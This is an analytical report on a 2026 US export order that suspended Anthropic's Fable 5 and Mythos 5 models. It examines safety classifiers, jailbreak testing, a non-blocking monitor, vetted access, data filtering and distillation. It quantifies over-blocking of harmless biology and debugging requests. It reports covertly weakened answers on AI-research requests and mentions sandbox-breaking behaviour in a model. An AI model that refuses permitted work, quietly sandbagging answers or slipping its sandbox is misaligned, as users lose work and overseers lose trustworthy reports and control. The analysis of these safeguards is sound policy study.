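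In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic called the weakness narrow and complained that officials had given only verbal evidence. The company later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the outcome, having just filed confidentially to go public at a valuation above $900 billion. Neither of its statements mentions the request to withdraw the model. But Katie Moussouris, who had read the research paper, also thought the government had overreacted. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which would mean they changed their minds within three days.

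Other explanations have less support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

Others suspected that the June order was revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But in the same month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company's models, although the dispute may have affected how they treated Anthropic.

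On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked Lutnick for the evidence. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. The department does not appear to have published a reply.

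### The choice of models

An export order can be overbroad in the models it covers or the users it shuts out. The June directive covered only two models but shut out an extremely broad range of users.

For years, the 40-bit limit applied to mass-market encryption from every American company, so a foreign customer who found Netscape's encryption too weak could not solve the problem by buying another American browser. Lutnick's order covered two versions of one model for less than three weeks, and people who needed AI for ordinary work could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor's model.

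It is less clear that Lutnick picked the right models. Hoefer describes two ways to decide. The government can ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than other available models do, which he calls an incremental-risk approach. Or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, even if others have it too. If Anthropic's account is correct, the order makes little sense on either approach, because attackers could use other models that the government did not restrict. If Sacks's account is correct, restricting Fable 5 is easy to justify.

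Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the broader approach too quickly, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. The broader approach is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. But almost every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so it could lead to a great many restrictions.

The decision to include Mythos 5 is harder to explain. The reported weakness was in the safeguards on Fable 5, which anyone could use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but only selected defenders could use it. Two weeks later the department allowed Mythos 5 back first, presumably because it trusted the organisations on the list. The encryption rules made a similar shift in 2000, when the customer's identity became more important than key length.

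### The choice of users

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries. His order applied to foreign persons in every country, including American allies, and Anthropic's response meant it affected Americans too.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably the number who had access to it, since few can have come to depend on it in three days. Nobody seems to have estimated how much work the shutdown prevented. Most people lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. Security specialists who needed the strongest model lost more, and Axios reports that the shutdown weakened allies' cyber capabilities. By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed the open letter against the order.

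The shutdown had one security advantage. A foreign intelligence service could have evaded a ban on its own country by using an account elsewhere, but it could not use a model that Anthropic had switched off for everyone. That protection lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with the four to seven months by which the UK AI Security Institute thinks open models trail in cyber skills. The stricter safety classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned may matter more. Anthropic could have built it without a shutdown, but might not have hurried.

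The exemption for listed organisations resembled the encryption exemptions for banks, insurers and online merchants, but those covered types of business, so a company could work out whether it qualified. The June list named particular organisations, and Lutnick could change it whenever he liked. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which had accepted similar limits on GPT-5.6, said he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

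### What a published threshold or a nationality check would have changed

A published threshold would have made the choice of models more predictable. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the bureau could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them as a control under an existing category in the export rules. Anthropic could then have checked before 9 June whether Fable 5 needed a licence, and the same rule would have applied to its competitors.

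A threshold would not necessarily have made the order narrower. If the bureau had set one at the most serious ability in Amazon's report, the rule would, by Anthropic's account, also have covered at least eight other models. Among them were Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an American licence could hardly have kept from foreigners. A threshold at the full cyber ability of Mythos 5 would have covered far fewer models. But unless it took safeguards into account, it would have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alike, because they are the same model underneath. A compute threshold would also have treated them alike.

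The argument in June was mostly about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, so a threshold would also have needed a rule for when a weakness in them is serious enough for the government to act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a weakness by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic would benefit from the first criterion, since its main defence in June was that other models could do the same. The criteria are still sensible, and the department has published none of its own.

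Even a well-chosen threshold would not have helped the users if the licence still applied to all foreign persons, because Anthropic would have had to shut out the same people.

A nationality check would have let Americans keep using the models but would have been difficult to run. The legal definition of a foreign person leaves out lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would have needed to know users' immigration status as well as their citizenship. Many people also use the models through another company's software. The National Law Review warns that businesses build these models into internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on requests from foreign employees or contractors. Each business would have had to find out who made those requests. Given the bureau's 2009 advice, it is not surprising that Anthropic had no system ready.

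Some Americans would also have avoided the check, much as many had settled for the version of Netscape's browser with weaker encryption because it was easier to get. Many Fable 5 users would probably have switched to Opus 4.8 rather than send Anthropic a copy of their passport.

Even a perfect nationality check would have excluded a hospital in Toronto. To spare such users, the department would have had to limit the order to the countries and military users in the regulation it cited. Anthropic could probably have blocked those countries faster than it could verify everyone's nationality, though a capable intelligence service would have gotten around the block. Officials could also have given the company a few days to separate its users. Whether that delay would have been safe depends on how serious the weakness was, and the government has not published the evidence needed to judge that.

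## Whether dangerous skills can be restricted without restricting ordinary use

Even a government that restricts exactly the right model can stop a lot of harmless work, because harmless and dangerous uses often need the same skill. The best evidence on whether a developer can separate the two comes from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic screens each request instead of restricting the whole model, and several outside testers have measured how much the screening hinders ordinary users.

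### Skills with two uses

Programmers and attackers both have to start by finding a software flaw. Their work differs only afterwards, when the programmer writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A careful programmer may also write an exploit to check that the patch works. Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of the version before it. A criminal who ran the same search would get a list of possible ways into Firefox.

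Medicine and weapons overlap in a similar way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic also tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone designing a dangerous virus could use the same ability.

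Two people can send identical requests for opposite reasons, and a filter that checks only the request has to allow both or block both. More context helps, but Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a second, smaller AI program that screens requests and answers. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model. When one flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have switched the fallback on.

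To build a classifier, Anthropic writes rules about what to block, prepares training examples based on those rules, and trains the program on them. The classifier blocks clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin limits the damage from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a request past the safeguards, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only something in the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

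An example with invented numbers shows why catching more attacks usually means blocking more harmless requests. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score. Harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer chooses a cutoff and blocks every request that scores above it.

| Cutoff | Average score of harmful requests | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
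|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 stops most of the attacks that used to get through, but it blocks seven times as many harmless requests. In the last row, the developer has retrained the classifier to separate the two groups better, which reduces misses without adding false alarms. Retraining takes longer than moving the cutoff, and it can't help when an attacker and an ordinary user send identical requests.

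Fable 5's filters appear hard to bypass. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. When testers did not try to evade the filters, Fable 5 made no progress on tests of cyberattack skills. But a developer can count the requests it blocks much more easily than the attacks it misses, so the public knows far more about the filters' false alarms than about missed attacks.

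### What the filters cost at launch

Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, reports 2 percent. This figure is lower because it covers only GDPval-AA, a test of realistic professional work, while most of the fallbacks in the full index came from science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds results from Vals AI, another testing company, and from the team behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

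| What the tester counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| User sessions, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Professional tasks in GDPval-AA | 2% |
| All tasks in the Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All these figures could be accurate. Most people rarely ask about viruses or software flaws, so an average over all users hides the few who ask about little else. A biologist would have gained almost nothing by using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

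The chance of a fallback also depends on session length. If the filters wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, and each request is independent, a session of 50 requests has about a 5 percent chance of at least one fallback (1 − 0.999^50), and a session of 500 has about a 39 percent chance. Programmers who leave the model working for hours could therefore see fallbacks often, even if the typical session has none.

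How much users lose when a fallback model answers depends on the task. Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, the score was 93.2 percent, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score was 55.6 percent, and Fable 5 dropped to 94th place. The filters must have flagged more than a third of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly, so users lost very little from the fallback on this test.

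The safeguards also had drawbacks that test scores don't measure. According to The Decoder, rerouted requests still counted towards the customer's bill. Anthropic also began storing all traffic with the model for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified tests on these terms because they would have exposed its private questions.

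Anthropic secretly made Fable 5 give weaker answers to requests about building frontier AI models. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company estimated this affected 0.03 percent of traffic, and that it made the restriction visible within a day of the launch, after researchers protested. Users who are refused can try another model, but they may rely on a poor answer if they don't know it was deliberately weakened. Jeremy Howard also objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for the research it denied to others. His objection is reasonable because a company that decides what counts as dangerous can also use its filters against competitors.

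### The broader filter of July

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier to stop the technique that had led to the June directive. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but warned that it would also flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

Mercor, which tests models on professional work, compares the two versions in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. On its software test, APEX-SWE, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8 percent. Nearly all of the loss came from the part on diagnosing program failures from logs and similar records, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 percent. The score on the part about connecting pieces of software fell only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score hardly changed, going from 43.6 to 43.3 percent.

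The pattern fits the problem of shared skills, since debugging a program is a lot like searching it for weaknesses. Fable 5 still did better than Opus 4.8, which scored 45.3 percent, but the new filter cut its lead of about 20 points roughly in half. If rerouted tasks scored as well as Opus 4.8 usually does, the filter would have to reroute about half of the test to cause that drop. The true share may be smaller, because switching models partway through a task can itself lower scores.

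### Corrections from August to November

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August it replaced this filter, after rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts and retraining it. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, biology fallbacks, in which a weaker model handles the request, fell by about 85 percent. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology, and doctors with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that professionals therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for biological research or drug development.

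Anthropic changed its cyber filter on 1 September, and *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the drop came from letting Fable users search for software flaws, rather than from better detection. Anthropic still rerouted requests to write exploits, to test a network by attacking it, or to look for flaws in a compiled program without its source code. The last restriction seems sensible because a company checking its own software normally has the source code and an outside attacker often doesn't, but anyone can get the source code of open-source software. The restriction on exploits also affects defenders who need one to test a patch, and an attacker can still find a flaw with Fable and write the exploit some other way.

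Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores is a fairly direct measure of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test that Anthropic ran itself, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, with weaker Claude models finishing the tasks that its filters flagged. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its index on Fable 5.1, these fallback models wrote about 4 percent of the output. That figure is not directly comparable with the 8 percent from June, which was a share of tasks, because one task may need far more text than another.

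In November, according to Help Net Security, Anthropic's early tests of Fable 5.2 showed a further drop of about 60 percent in cyber blocks and about 40 percent in biology blocks. If these cuts compound with the earlier ones, cyber blocks had fallen to 16 percent of their summer level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks to 9 percent of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). These estimates are rough because Anthropic did not measure the same products each time. The cyber estimate also uses July's unusually broad filter as its baseline, so some of the improvement only reversed that change.

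Anthropic itself produced both the figures showing fewer blocks and the claim that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. It has a commercial reason to block less, because customers notice false alarms and complain about them, while most of the harm from a missed attack falls on strangers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, who said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. In June the government had pushed for more blocking, which led to the July filter. Anthropic's claim would be much easier to believe if an outside body tested each new version for missed attacks.

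Anthropic also runs a monitor that doesn't block anything. After each answer, Claude assesses whether the conversation was harmful, and the company can review flagged conversations later. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 the monitor catches 78 percent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures compare the monitor with that classifier, so they don't account for attacks that both miss. A false alarm reduces the user's privacy somewhat but doesn't interrupt their work. The monitor suits harms that build up over many requests, because a reviewer can step in partway through, but it is little use when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

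### Full access for vetted users

Developers can check who is asking for access, which a filter cannot do. Anthropic gives Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, to people and organisations it has approved. It has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences that lifts only the biology restrictions. In September, OpenAI similarly gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities, while the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

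Vetting can solve the problem of identical requests, because a developer can answer a hospital's security team differently from an anonymous user. But it excludes everyone the developer has not yet approved. In June, Anthropic promised to open a biology programme within weeks. By August it had enrolled the first participants, but it was still limiting researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. In September only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a foreign laboratory had to wait, however harmless its work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by November the company had recently expanded its programmes for security and biomedical work, and that organisations in those fields could apply.

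Delays like these probably hurt small organisations most. A large bank can apply and wait, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source program may have no employer to vouch for them. The encryption exemptions had a similar weakness, since they began with banks and took years to reach online merchants.

Anthropic has found one way to help defenders without vetting each of them. Claude Security, its product for scanning a customer's code and suggesting repairs, runs on Mythos 5.2, and business customers can use it without being in the cyber programme. They benefit from the model's skill in finding flaws, but only through a tool built for repair. This works for common tasks that a developer can turn into a product, though it does much less for a researcher with an unusual question.

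Vetting also depends on judging people correctly. Anthropic has blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports. A laboratory job is evidence of a legitimate need, but some of the people best able to misuse a model also work in laboratories, so developers still need to monitor the users they approve.

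### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill from forming. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models knew much less about the dangerous subjects but did as well on unrelated tests as models trained on the unfiltered text. They also resisted relearning the knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed after much less further training.

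The resistance is impressive by comparison, but the attack was small. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). A single Nvidia A100 chip at full speed could do this in about 11 hours. A well-funded attacker could train for much longer, though collecting enough suitable text would be difficult.

Anthropic researchers found a weaker effect in a similar experiment, also published in August 2025. Filtering closed about a third of the gap between a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons and the score expected from guessing, with no significant loss on harmless subjects. Both experiments suggest that a developer can remove some dangerous knowledge with little effect on other knowledge, at least in biology and in fairly small models.

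It is uncertain whether filtering training data would work for the most capable models. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a model with a search tool could look it up. A strong model may also work out what its training text left out. In Anthropic's test with gene-therapy viruses, the models answered using general biological reasoning, without training for that task. Preventing this might require removing so much biology from the training text that the model became useless to doctors.

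Software is harder still, because a model learns to repair programs from the same text that teaches it how they fail. But Anthropic has had some success in holding back a narrow skill in a related field. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's progress in certain kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models. Anthropic reports that the model's performance in these areas stayed at about the level of Opus 5.5 and that its general programming did not suffer. No outside tester appears to have confirmed this. Writing exploits is probably closer to ordinary programming than designing language models is, so limiting it with the same method might do more harm to a model's ordinary programming.

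### Filters work only on the developer's servers

Anthropic changed Fable's filters four times in the five months after launch, and each change reached every user of the current model without anyone installing anything. The 40-bit encryption limit stayed in place for more than four years, and the weak methods remained in installed software after it ended. If a filter is too broad, its developer can correct it within weeks, so launching with excessive restrictions does much less lasting damage than a badly chosen key length did.

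This advantage disappears when the developer publishes the weights. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifier, and the developer cannot see what they ask or check who they are. Changes to the training are the only method developers have tried that stays with the model after publication. A law that let developers release dangerous models if they used filters would therefore suit closed models but be very hard for developers of open models to satisfy.

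Distillation also weakens the filters, because a competitor can train a new model on Fable's answers and release it without filters. Anthropic says its newest protections cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. A distiller would then need 10 to 100 times as many requests to get the same data. That would seriously hinder a company that already runs thousands of fake accounts, but perhaps not stop it.

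A filter mostly burdens defenders once an open model has the same skill, which in cybersecurity may take only four to seven months. Anthropic could then relax the filter, as it did when it began letting Fable users search for flaws.
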